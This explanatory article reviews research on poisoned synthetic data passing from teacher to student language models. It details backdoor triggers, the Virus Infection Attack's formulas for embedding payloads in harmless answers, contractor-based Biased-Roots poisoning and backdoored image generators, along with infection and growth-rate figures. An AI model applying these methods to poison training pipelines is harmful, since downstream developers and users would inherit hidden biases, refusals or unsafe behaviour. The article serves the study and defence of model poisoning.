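# How poisoned content spreads through synthetic training data from one model generation to the next

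## What is poisoned synthetic data, and how does it pass from model to model?

Synthetic data are training examples written by a language model instead of a person. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts billions of the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts a large body of example text well. People used to write nearly all of that text, but developers now have models write a growing part of it. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reasons: the supply of human text is limited, collecting more is slow and expensive, and developers can control the style and difficulty of the examples they generate.

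The teacher is the model that writes or scores the examples, and the student is the model that trains on them. A generation is one round in which a model produces data and a successor trains on it.

Poison is content that someone plants in training data to change a model's behaviour. If a teacher model trained on poisoned data generates training data for a student model, the student may pick up the planted behaviour even though the attacker never touched the student's dataset. Contamination is a broader term for any unwanted content that passes between models this way, including accidents such as a factual error that the teacher keeps repeating.

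### From a poisoned dataset to the next teacher

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, describe the basic case with two developers, A and B. Developer A fine-tunes a model, which means further training an existing general model (in their experiments, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights) on a few thousand questions and answers. An attacker has poisoned 2 per cent of them. In one scenario, A's model learns a false value for the mathematical constant e from the poisoned examples.

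Developer B, who may be the same organisation as A, wants to train a new model and uses A's model as the teacher. B first collects prompts from public datasets, real users, or people paid to write them. The teacher answers every prompt, and B trains the student on the resulting pairs. The attacker has no say over B's prompts, so visible poison reaches the student only if the teacher's answers to those prompts contain it.

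One way poison could get into A's data is through the open web. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used a simulation, without posting anything, to estimate how often a comment under a web page would end up in a training corpus. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comment sections, 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the usual filters. Together, these rates mean that a comment would get through on about 0.13 per cent of pages. Earlier research had found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to comment on between 100,000 and a million pages to get that many through, which is within reach of automated tools.

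The teacher's answers usually pass through a filter before the student trains on them. Common steps, according to van Duijn and colleagues, are removing near-duplicates, discarding text that a reference model finds very improbable, checking the format, and having another model score what remains. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a technical report by the chip maker NVIDIA on two of its open models, describes one such filter. A model called Gemma 4 produced most of the translated training text by translating English documents into Indian languages, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored 75 or above and sent the rest back for rewriting and a second check. It concedes that Gemma 4 may favour its own translations when scoring them. Checks like these test for bad writing and wrong answers, so a fluent answer with something planted in it could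 still score well.

Once B has trained the student, B or anyone else with access to that model can use it as the teacher for another student.

### What travels

The payload is the text or behaviour that the attacker wants the model to produce, such as the false value of e. It may be visible in the synthetic data, in which case anyone who knows what to look for can find and delete it.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. One backdoor that Liang and colleagues tested made a model refuse any request containing the trigger. Backdoors are hard to trace through synthetic data because, if B's prompts never contain the trigger, the teacher gives ordinary answers and a reader of the dataset finds nothing wrong. Experiments are needed to show whether the student still acquires the backdoor.

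A trait can also pass through text that has no visible connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a deliberately misaligned teacher model write stories and code, filtered the results, and fine-tuned aligned student models on them. The students took on the targeted social biases and largely kept their general abilities. The method used no payload text or trigger, so searching for either would not have revealed the poisoning.

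Researchers measure poisoning in models and in the synthetic data those models generate. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which a model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. The infection rate is the share of synthetic examples that contain the payload. The two rates can differ greatly. When Liang and colleagues planted the false value of e by a standard method, the teacher's attack success rate on questions about e was 100 per cent, but the infection rate of the data it then generated was 0.22 per cent.

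Prompts that copy themselves between running AI agents are a separate problem from poisoned synthetic data. An agent reads a message telling it to repeat an instruction in its own messages, and the next agent does the same. This doesn't change any model's weights, so deleting the messages stops the spread. Poisoned training data changes the weights of the model trained on it, so the effects remain after a conversation ends.

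### Where developers use synthetic data

Developers now use model-written text at every main stage of training. The longest stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens of general text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model Trinity Large. Roughly 6.5 trillion of these came from rephrasing web pages, for instance by turning an article into questions and answers. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and its academic partners, describes small models trained only on synthetic text, which was generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. It also notes that many leading laboratories mix data from their strongest models into pretraining.

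Rephrasing removes only some of the poison. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting by a model destroyed unnatural strings, such as those meant to make a model output nonsense, but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims meant to shift a model's beliefs. Claims can survive because they are part of the page's meaning, which a good rephraser preserves.

After pretraining, a model goes through instruction tuning, where it learns how to respond to users from example requests and answers. These examples can come from other models. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an open model trained on an NVIDIA dataset whose questions and answers came from two families of Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. The instruction data in *Motif 3* (2026) also came mainly from NVIDIA's collections. A fault in one popular teacher model could therefore turn up in models whose developers never used that teacher directly.

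Reasoning traces are long worked solutions that teach a model to think through a problem before answering. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used traces from other companies' models, taking mathematics and science traces from Kimi K3, proofs from DeepSeek V4 Pro and competitive programming traces from GLM-5.2. The practice also suits smaller developers. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) treats fine-tuning on a large model's traces as a practical way for smaller models to gain reasoning ability without reinforcement learning, a more expensive method in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

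A model learns from preference data which of two answers is better. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier models also help produce these data, either by writing the candidate answers or by ranking them. NVIDIA used models for both tasks when it trained one of its specialist teachers, with a model judging each answer against a fixed answer from Gemma 4.

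### What the student sees of the teacher

Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model, and the form it takes determines how much of the teacher the student is exposed to. For a prompt that calls for "yes" or "no", the teacher might give "yes" a probability of 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent.

In text distillation, the student is trained only on the answers that the teacher writes. A single answer would be one word, most likely "yes", with no sign that the teacher gave "no" a 30% probability. The developer would have to run the same prompt many times to recover the 70–30 split, and if the teacher always gives its most likely answer, "no" never appears. This is the usual method when the teacher is a commercial model and outsiders can access only its text.

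Probability distillation shows the student both numbers. If $s$ is the student's own probability for "yes", training minimises

$$-0.7\log s - 0.3\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s = 0.7$. The student learns the teacher's hesitation along with its answer.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, and training then corrects it using the teacher's probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that this method is attractive because the student gets guidance on its own mistakes, which a teacher's finished answer might never include. In a common version, the correction is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability for the chosen token to the student's. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" 70 per cent and "no" 30 per cent, while the student gives them 40 and 60 per cent. If the student writes "no", the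 correction is $\log(0.3/0.6) \approx -0.69$, and training makes "no" less likely. If it writes "yes", the correction is $\log(0.7/0.4) \approx +0.56$, and training makes "yes" more likely. The corrections are zero once the two models' probabilities match.

These differences could be large for poison. If a poisoned teacher gives the first token of its payload a probability of one in a thousand, the payload shows up in about one answer in a thousand with text distillation. With probability distillation, the raised probability is in the training data every time, even when the answer looks clean. Song and Zheng note that in on-policy distillation, a token the student almost never writes gets little direct correction when the teacher scores only the tokens the student chose. A payload that is foreign to the student might therefore rarely come up.

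Details of the method can change this. NVIDIA used all three forms for Nemotron 3.5 Super. In the probability stage, which ran over a trillion tokens, it passed on the teacher's individual probabilities for only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and combined the rest into one figure. The student would not have received a separate probability for a payload token ranked below those 128. DeepSeek-V4, by contrast, compares the teacher's and student's probabilities over the whole vocabulary during on-policy distillation, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

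### What carries over between generations

A developer who repeats this loop has to decide whether to keep the old data. Replacement means training each generation only on the newest synthetic data, while accumulation means adding the new data to all the earlier data. If a developer starts with 100,000 human-written examples and adds 100,000 synthetic ones per generation, the human examples still make up a quarter of the total after three rounds of accumulation. Under replacement, they are gone after the first round.

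Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write a more general mix for round $t$ as

$$\mathcal{D}_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0 + \lambda_t\, p_{\theta_t},$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ the synthetic share. Pure replacement is the case $\lambda_t = 1$. Their subject is model collapse, the loss of rare content and then of quality when models train repeatedly on model output, which happens without any attacker. For poison, accumulation cuts both ways. Clean human data dilute it, but a poisoned batch also stays in the pool for good.

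Developers also choose which weights each generation starts from. In a restart, every generation begins from the same original model, so only the dataset carries information forward. In continual training, each generation begins from its predecessor's weights, so it also inherits what the predecessor learned. Developers use both arrangements. In *Motif 3*, a preliminary model helped produce training data, but the final student started afresh from the pretrained model. NVIDIA started Nemotron 3.5 Super from the weights of its predecessor, Nemotron 3 Super. Roe and colleagues found that in preference training, traits grew reliably only when training was continual, so results from one arrangement may not apply to the other.

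### The growth factor

Whether poison fades or spreads depends on its growth factor, which is the poisoned share of a model's outputs divided by the poisoned share of its training data. A factor above 1 means the poison spreads. In a hypothetical example, 2 per cent of a teacher's training data is poisoned and 0.1 per cent of its outputs are. The factor is 0.05, and another round at the same rate would leave 0.005 per cent. If 3 per cent of the outputs are poisoned instead, the factor is 1.5, and at that rate the poisoned share grows to 4.5 per cent in the next round and about 15 per cent after five rounds in total.

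This growth cannot continue at the same rate, because the poisoned share cannot exceed 100 per cent. At an 80 per cent share, even a model that produced nothing but poison would have a factor of only 1.25. The factor can also change when the share is very low, because a handful of poisoned examples may be too few for the model to learn from. A factor measured at 2 per cent is therefore a poor guide to the factor at 0.01 per cent or 50 per cent.

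The growth factor describes only the model, but a developer's other choices also affect the share of poisoned data. In the growing case above, 300 of the 10,000 answers were poisoned. A filter that catches half of them and discards nothing else leaves 150 in 9,850, or 1.5 per cent, which is below the starting 2 per cent. Mixing in an equal amount of clean human text halves that share. So a payload with a growth factor above 1 can still die out in a particular pipeline.

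The false value of e did not spread that far. The teacher had learned it perfectly, but it appeared in only 0.22 per cent of the teacher's answers, which is 0.11 times its 2 per cent share of the training data.

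## Why does most ordinary poison not reach the next model?

All 21 ordinary attacks that Liang and colleagues tried on Llama 3 faded in the synthetic data. Six had no trigger and aimed to steer the model's opinion of Donald Trump, teach it a false value of e, or make it recommend OpenAI as the best technology company. The researchers tried each aim with both free-standing text and question-and-answer pairs. The other 15 were backdoors, which combined five published methods with three behaviours: obeying harmful requests, giving negative feedback and refusing to help. Each teacher trained on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, so at a poisoning rate of 2 per cent, 80 or 100 of them were poisoned.

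In the teacher models, 13 of the 15 backdoors had attack success rates above 84 per cent. Yet the data that the backdoored teachers generated had infection rates of 0.00 to 0.45 per cent. For the attacks without triggers, the rates were 0.00 to 1.10 per cent. The highest growth factor was therefore 0.55, and all the others were below 0.25.

In Liang and colleagues' tables, 9 of the 21 infection rates exceed 0.1 per cent, although they write that infection stayed below that level when they varied the poisoning rate. The highest rate, 1.10 per cent, came from the false value of e planted as free-standing text. Some of the low rates are weak evidence of resilience, because the attack had already failed in the teacher, which left little to pass on. The poison promoting OpenAI, for example, succeeded on at most 5.26 per cent of test questions in the teacher.

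Even when the infection rate is very low, a student might still learn from the few poisoned examples in its data. To check this, Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models in a row. The first trained on the original poison, and each later one trained on the output of the one before. The attack success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation.

### Why the payload seldom comes up

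Ordinary poison makes a model very likely to produce its payload on a narrow set of inputs, such as questions about e or prompts containing a trigger, and unlikely to produce it elsewhere. This suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden, since people would soon notice a payload that kept appearing in unrelated answers. But the next developer chooses the prompts used to generate the synthetic data, and few ordinary prompts contain the targeted topic or trigger, so the payload rarely enters the next model's training data.

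Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts falls in that region. The teacher produces the payload with probability $a$ on those prompts and $b$ on all the others. The infection rate is then

$$qa + (1-q)b.$$

If $b$ is zero, the infection rate cannot exceed $q$, even when the attack works every time.

To estimate $q$, Liang and colleagues analysed more than 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets and calculated what share related to their poison. Tulu-3 appears twice in the table below because it was the base dataset for both the Trump and the OpenAI attacks. The last column converts the shares into approximate counts.

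| Prompt set | Prompts | Relevant share | Relevant prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 (general instructions) | 939,343 | 0.09% | 845 |
| HH-RLHF (safety training) | 160,800 | 0.23% | 370 |
| Tulu-3 (general instructions) | 939,343 | 0.24% | 2,254 |
| OpenO1 (reasoning) | 3,201,061 | 0.00% | at most 160 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that an attacker gains nothing from raising the poisoning rate, even to 40 per cent. More poison can raise $a$, but it does not affect $q$. For e, the question-and-answer version already worked every time, so more poison could not improve it.

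This argument depends on $b$ staying close to zero, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't always. The attack on e used OpenO1, where the share of relevant prompts rounds to 0.00 per cent, yet the payload appeared in 0.22 per cent of answers with one version of the poison and 1.10 per cent with the other. Most of those answers were probably to prompts that the count had left out. For example, a maths problem can call for e without being about e. The claim that more poison would never help is therefore too strong, although a low $q$ explains why most of the rates are so small. Liang and colleagues' attack avoids this problem by raising $b$, so that the payload appears in answers to unrelated prompts.

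### Tests by other researchers

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found the same resilience even with probability distillation. They took six backdoored versions of Llama 2 that answered harmful requests when a trigger was present, and distilled each into a clean Llama 2 using prompts from the public dataset Alpaca. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to between 10.3 and 93.3 per cent of requests, and the students did so for fewer than 6 per cent. For three of the six backdoors, the trigger did not make the student more harmful. The triggers appeared in at most about 1 per cent of Alpaca's prompts, which fits the explanation, but the experiment did not vary that share.

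Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) did vary it in *Inherited or Learned?*. Their teacher models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, refused to help when a prompt contained a particular two-letter string. Smaller student models then learned from each teacher on 3,000 prompts. To test whether a student had learned the trigger, the researchers measured how often it refused prompts with that string and subtracted its average refusal rate for six other two-letter strings. A score of 1 would mean a perfect backdoor, and 0 that the student didn't distinguish the trigger from the other strings.

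When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, the scores were within 0.004 of zero in every model family. The researchers then added prompts for Qwen that ended with the trigger string. The score was only 0.008 with 60 of these prompts, but it rose to 0.513 with 150. The teacher had the backdoor throughout, so the difference came from whether the prompts activated it. This is the most direct evidence that prompt coverage matters, though it comes from one simple trigger and students with at most a billion weights.

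### Share or count

Sumit and colleagues point out that their design cannot show whether the student needed 150 triggered prompts or 5 per cent of the dataset, because the total was always 3,000. The difference matters for a large dataset. In the whole of Tulu-3, a share of 0.09 per cent is about 845 prompts, which is well over 150 but far below 5 per cent. In a sample of 5,000, the same share is only four or five prompts.

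The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data comes from poison that attackers plant directly. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. They made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

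Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

If synthetic data behave like pretraining data, a developer who used every prompt in Tulu-3 could pass on a payload even if fewer than one answer in a thousand carried it. The 845 relevant prompts are more than three times the 250 documents that sufficed in pretraining. A developer who sampled 5,000 prompts would probably be safe. But synthetic data may behave differently. Souly and colleagues' documents all repeated one trigger and one unmistakable behaviour, whereas 845 questions about a public figure and their answers would vary in wording. Liang and colleagues trained their models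 on only a few thousand examples, too few to settle what would happen with a dataset the size of Tulu-3.

Adding clean data can even strengthen poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 600 short exchanges in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name from an 1838 book. When the researchers asked the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model general questions as Michael, 8.1 per cent of its answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. The figure rose to 71.9 per cent when they kept the 600 poisoned exchanges and added 20,000 clean ones, in which users with other names got modern bird names.

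Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so nothing in those examples ties the old-fashioned style to the name rather than the task. The clean examples contain the task without the name, so the name distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The number of poisoned examples still mattered. A Gemma model reached 77.3 per cent with 600 poisoned exchanges, but only 7.7 per cent with 100 in a dataset of the same size. The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data weakened the effect. A real synthetic dataset contains both similar and unrelated clean examples, so it is hard to predict whether they would strengthen or weaken the effect overall.

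Other results suggest that dilution helps. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), which studies poison written by a teacher model, reports that mixing in clean data can weaken the attack if the defender has enough trusted data. Graf and colleagues planted preferences without any trigger in the pretraining data of small models, and the effect shrank gradually as they reduced the poison. Their smallest model preferred the planted option 18.6 percentage points more often when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, and 3.0 points more often at 0.001 per cent. The count and share of poison fell together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it suggests that a general preference has no sharp threshold like the one for the gibberish backdoor. A count such as 250 should not be read as a safety limit for every kind of poison.

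### Distillation as a cleaning method

The same reasoning about prompts once made distillation look like a way to remove backdoors. In *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, Yoshida and Fujino (2020) proposed it for image classifiers, where the trigger is a special mark on the picture. The user of a suspect model runs clean, unlabelled images through it and trains a new model on the outputs. Clean images do not set off the backdoor, so the new model should learn only the legitimate behaviour. In their experiments, the new model performed as well as one that never had a backdoor.

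*Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) used the backdoored classifier as the student rather than the teacher. The teacher was a copy of that classifier, fine-tuned on a small set of clean images, and training penalised the student for concentrating on different parts of an image than the teacher did. With 5 per cent of the clean training data, distillation reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99.04 to 7.22 per cent, compared with 37.36 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on the same images. Distillation also reduced accuracy on clean images from 83.5 to 80.83 per cent. Because the method repairs an existing model, these results are not evidence of what a new student picks up from synthetic data.

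Later work found the cleaning incomplete. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022), Xia, Wang and colleagues judged that attacks still succeeded too often to ignore after Li and colleagues' method. They reduced the success rate further by also comparing how the attention patterns in different layers relate to one another. *BeDKD* (2025), which proposes another defence, notes that cleaning by fine-tuning or distillation takes a lot of clean data and still leaves part of the backdoor in place.

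The inputs used for distillation can also let a backdoor reach the student. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, warn that this can happen when a developer lacks the original training data and distils on artificial inputs instead. An attacker who can tamper with the inputs can backdoor the student even if the teacher is clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, added marked images that had been altered so that a clean teacher put them in the attacker's chosen category, and the student learned to connect the mark with that category.

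Whether poison passes from one language model to another depends heavily on the form of distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to refuse when a trigger was present, then distilled them on data without deliberately triggered examples. After text distillation, the students refused 1.72 per cent of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19 per cent for models that never had a poisoned teacher. After probability distillation, one student refused 46 per cent of triggered prompts when the trigger was a random number. When the trigger was made of words common in the prompts, the highest rate was 85.5 per cent.

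Mansurov and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on distillation as a barrier. Their result for text distillation agrees with Liang and colleagues' account, but the 46 per cent is hard to explain by prompt coverage alone. An attacker who expects distillation can also prepare for it. De Muri and colleagues did so in later experiments, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, optimised triggers to pass to student models trained on clean data.

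## How can poison be designed to reappear in a model's ordinary outputs?

Ordinary poison reappears when a prompt touches the attacker's topic or contains the trigger, but few of the next developer's prompts do. Liang and colleagues' Virus Infection Attack makes the payload appear whatever the prompt is about. Other attacks attach the payload to something the developer is very likely to ask for, such as a task the student model has to learn or, with image generators, a common kind of object.

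### Hiding the payload inside ordinary answers

The attacker takes a harmless question and answer, such as a request for a travel itinerary and its reply, and inserts the payload into the answer without changing the question, rather than writing separate poisoned examples. After training on enough of these examples, the model inserts the payload into answers on many subjects. One teacher model, for example, interrupted an answer about faint galaxies with praise for OpenAI.

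The attacker chooses where to insert the payload and what to write around it. Let $c$ be the prompt and the answer up to the insertion point, $s$ the payload with its surrounding text, and $r$ the rest of the original answer. In simplified form, Liang and colleagues look for choices that make this product as large as possible:

$$\frac{1}{P_{\text{clean}}(r \mid c)} \times P_{\text{poisoned}}(s \mid c) \times P_{\text{poisoned}}(r \mid c, s).$$

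The first term measures how hard it is for a clean model to predict the rest of the answer from the insertion point. It is largest where many continuations are plausible, because the payload is then not competing with one much likelier continuation. The second term is the probability that the poisoned model writes the payload at that point, and the third is the probability that it then continues with the original answer. The third term keeps the payload from disrupting the text, which would make the insertion easier to spot.

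To find open insertion points, Liang and colleagues count phrases in instruction datasets. Each phrase gets the score

$$\log N_{\text{phrase}} - \log N_{\text{top}},$$

where $N_{\text{phrase}}$ is the number of examples that contain the phrase and $N_{\text{top}}$ is the number in which its most common continuation follows. Suppose two phrases each occur 1,000 times. If the most common continuation of one follows it 20 times, its score is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. If the most common continuation of the other follows it 900 times, its score is only about 0.1. The attacker would insert the payload after the first phrase.

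The text around the payload, which Liang and colleagues call the shell, serves the other two terms. The simplest shell is a pair of quotation marks. In a more elaborate one, a language model writes linking text before and after the payload so that it reads as part of the answer. The attacker can also pick answers on a subject close to the payload, such as answers about leadership for a political message. Liang and colleagues choose the insertion point and the shell separately, which they concede may miss the best combination.

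For a backdoor, the payload is a plain-text description of a poisoned exchange, both request and response. The synthetic data therefore spread text about the backdoor, and a student model trained on this text may not behave as described.

### How far the payload spread

Liang and colleagues used the same Llama 3 model and 2 per cent poisoning rate as in their tests of ordinary poison. The table gives the infection rates for their three attacks without triggers.

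| Position of the payload | Opinion of Trump | False value of e | Promotion of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer (ordinary poison) | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Start of a harmless answer | 1.30% | 0.16% | 0.36% |
| Random position | 65.14% | 40.38% | 66.74% |
| End of a harmless answer | 77.96% | 0.22% | 73.38% |
| After a high-scoring three-word phrase | 72.44% | 28.68% | 66.14% |
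| After a high-scoring four-word phrase | 85.64% | 62.38% | 87.82% |

For the attack on opinions of Trump, the infection rate rose from 0.20 to as much as 85.64 per cent. Most of the gain came from just putting the payload inside harmless answers, since even a random position gave rates between 40 and 67 per cent. Searching for insertion points clearly helped only with four-word phrases. In two of the three tasks, adding the payload at the end did nearly as well as searching.

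It failed completely for the false value of e. The answers in that dataset are long worked solutions, so the teacher may often have reached its length limit before the final sentence, but this is a guess.

A growth factor of 43 is surprising because a model that reproduced its training data faithfully would put the payload in about 2 per cent of its answers. Liang and colleagues assume such a model when they derive their formula. The growth might come from how the teacher model selects words. If the payload follows a phrase 2 per cent of the time, and hundreds of other continuations share the remaining 98 per cent with none above 1 per cent, a model that always selected the most likely continuation would write the payload every time. This would explain why open insertion points help, but it wouldn't explain the payloads at the end of answers, where the main alternative is to stop writing.

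The attack also worked with all 15 backdoors that had faded in their ordinary form, with infection rates from 21.97 to 66.65 per cent. For a standard backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests, the rate rose from 0.05 to 64.53 per cent.

### The cost in the first model

The backdoors often worked less well in the teacher once the attacker had embedded them in harmless answers. Success rates for obeying harmful requests hardly changed, but those for negative feedback and refusal fell in nine of ten cases, once from 100 to 18.5 per cent. A likely reason is that the teacher was trained on descriptions of the backdoor and not on examples of it.

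Liang and colleagues therefore tried a mixed variant, with half of the poisoned examples ordinary and half embedded. The teacher's success rate returned to at least 98 per cent in eight of the ten negative-feedback and refusal cases. Infection rates stayed high, between 24.82 and 78.72 per cent across all 15 backdoors. The mixed variant doesn't guarantee a working backdoor in the student, because the ordinary examples that restored the teacher's success don't carry over into the synthetic data.

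Success rates did not consistently fall in the attacks without triggers. With four-word phrases, success on questions about e was 94.74 per cent, against 100 per cent for ordinary poison, but success in promoting OpenAI rose from 5.26 to 68.42 per cent. These rates are rough because the published percentages are consistent with test sets of only 19 questions for e and OpenAI and 41 for Trump, so a single answer can move a result by several points. The infection rates are much more reliable, as they are consistent with sets of 5,000 answers.

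### What reached later models

Liang and colleagues report that student models trained on the infected data reached attack success rates comparable to their teachers'. In the five-generation experiment where ordinary poison faded, the Virus Infection Attack's success rate held steady and sometimes rose. They show this result in a chart, without exact rates in the text.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that planted text can sustain itself, but its conditions favoured the attacker. The prompts for the synthetic data came from different subsets of the same datasets as the training examples, so the attacker's chosen phrases were likely to appear in the teacher's answers as often as they had in training. The payload might appear less often if a developer's prompts called for a different style of answer.

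Some of the infected answers would also do little harm, because an answer counts as infected even if it goes on to contradict the payload. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the teacher gave the false value of e and then pointed out that the number was actually pi.

The more obvious weakness is that a payload in most of a model's answers is easy to notice. At an infection rate of 85.64 per cent, a developer who read three random answers would have a 99.7 per cent chance of seeing it. A model-written shell makes the insertion less jarring, but it also reduced the spread in two of the three tasks. With quotation marks as the shell, 57.48 per cent of answers contained the false value of e, compared with 14.48 per cent when a model wrote linking text. Even at the lower rate, a sample of 20 answers would contain the payload 96 per cent of the time. An attacker doesn't need rates this high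 to keep the poison spreading, and a payload that appeared less often could get past a developer who checked only a few answers.

### Poisoning the tasks that the student will learn

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) describe an attack they call Biased-Roots. The attacker has a small sample of the student model's prompts and pays a few of the contractors who write the teacher model's instruction data. Those contractors write answers that do the task correctly but also carry a message, such as an advertisement for a fictional company at the end of a product review summary. The attacker doesn't know which models the developers use and has no further access to the training.

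The teacher was a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The student was a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts from ten other tasks. In the targeted version, the attacker poisoned 25 examples of one of the student's tasks, summarising product reviews. The teacher then advertised the company in 69.4 per cent of its product-review summaries, and the student in 76.9 per cent. Neither model did so on other tasks, even closely related ones such as summarising film reviews.

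In the untargeted version, the attacker spread 50 poisoned examples across the student's tasks. On those tasks, the teacher produced advertisements in 69.2 per cent of its answers and the student in 73.6 per cent. On 50 tasks that neither model had trained on, the rates were 5.6 per cent for the teacher and 33.4 per cent for the student.

Chaudhari and colleagues describe this as distillation amplifying the bias, but the two models received very different doses. Only 0.5 per cent of the teacher's training examples contained advertisements, whereas about 69 per cent of the student's did, if the teacher behaved on the student's training prompts as it did in the tests. The growth factor would be about 138 for the teacher, compared with about 1.06 for the student on the same tasks and about 0.48 on unfamiliar ones. On these figures, nearly all the growth happened in the first model, and a later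 developer who used unfamiliar tasks would dilute the poison.

The design of the datasets probably helped the attack. Because the teacher's 20 tasks didn't overlap with the student's ten, every review summary of the targeted type in the teacher's fine-tuning data was poisoned, even though the stated poisoning rate was only 0.25 per cent. In a real project, a contractor's poisoned answers would probably be mixed with clean ones from many colleagues working on the same task, and it is unclear how much this would weaken the attack.

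Chaudhari and colleagues found much the same pattern when they changed the models and the message. The attack passed from a Qwen teacher to a Gemma student and from a Gemma teacher to a Qwen student. It also worked when the message wasn't a fixed piece of text. In one test, the poisoned examples were children's poems set in the United States whatever their title. The teacher then set 76 per cent of its own poems there, and the student 89 per cent. A search for a particular phrase would not find the poisoned poems. In another test, the teacher wrote password generators with predictable random numbers in 75.8 per cent of cases, and the student did so in 88.5 per cent.

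The teacher's rate on the targeted task barely changed with the method used to choose tokens. It stayed between 56.6 and 58.6 per cent under four methods, including one that always picks the most likely token. Using probability distillation instead of text distillation also made little difference. It raised the student's rate on the targeted task by 4.2 percentage points, but in the untargeted version it lowered the rate on unfamiliar tasks from 36.6 to 32.8 per cent.

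### Image generators that poison classifiers

Developers who have too few photographs to train an image classifier can use an image generator to make more. Most of these generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text prompt. An attacker who publishes a poisoned generator can affect every classifier trained on its pictures.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, trained a generator on images in which every picture of one category, such as golf balls, carried a faint pattern. The generator learned to add the pattern whenever a developer asked for a golf ball. The generated pictures were correctly labeled, because they did show golf balls. A classifier trained on them learned to connect the pattern with golf balls, so the attacker could make it label any other picture a golf ball by adding the pattern.

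This avoids the problem of rare prompts, because a developer who wants a classifier for ten categories has to ask for pictures of all ten. The poison can also persist without growing. If one category in ten carries the pattern in the generator's training data, and the generator copies it faithfully, one in ten of its pictures will carry the pattern, for a growth factor of 1.

Lu and colleagues found that generators copied simple patterns better than detailed ones. They trained the generators from scratch on small images, then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. A coarse wave pattern succeeded on 99.61 per cent of test images, compared with 96.80 per cent when they poisoned the classifier's data directly. A finer pattern succeeded on 63.29 per cent through the generator and 98.79 per cent with direct poisoning.

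Most attackers would start from an existing generator, because training one from scratch is expensive. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on images with a fine pattern, the attack succeeded only 2.5 per cent of the time. Stable Diffusion erased the pattern because it compresses images and smooths out small details. They then designed a smoother pattern that was the same on every image, and changed the training to keep patterned and clean images apart. With these changes, the success rate rose to 46.5 per cent, although they also made the pattern stronger in the test images than in the training images.

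One part of the new training kept the pattern out of the other categories. Without that part, the pattern appeared in pictures of every category and the success rate fell to 0.2 per cent, because a classifier can't learn to link a pattern to golf balls if it appears on every kind of object. This backdoor works only if its pattern stays in one category, whereas the Virus Infection Attack benefits from spreading its payload as widely as possible.

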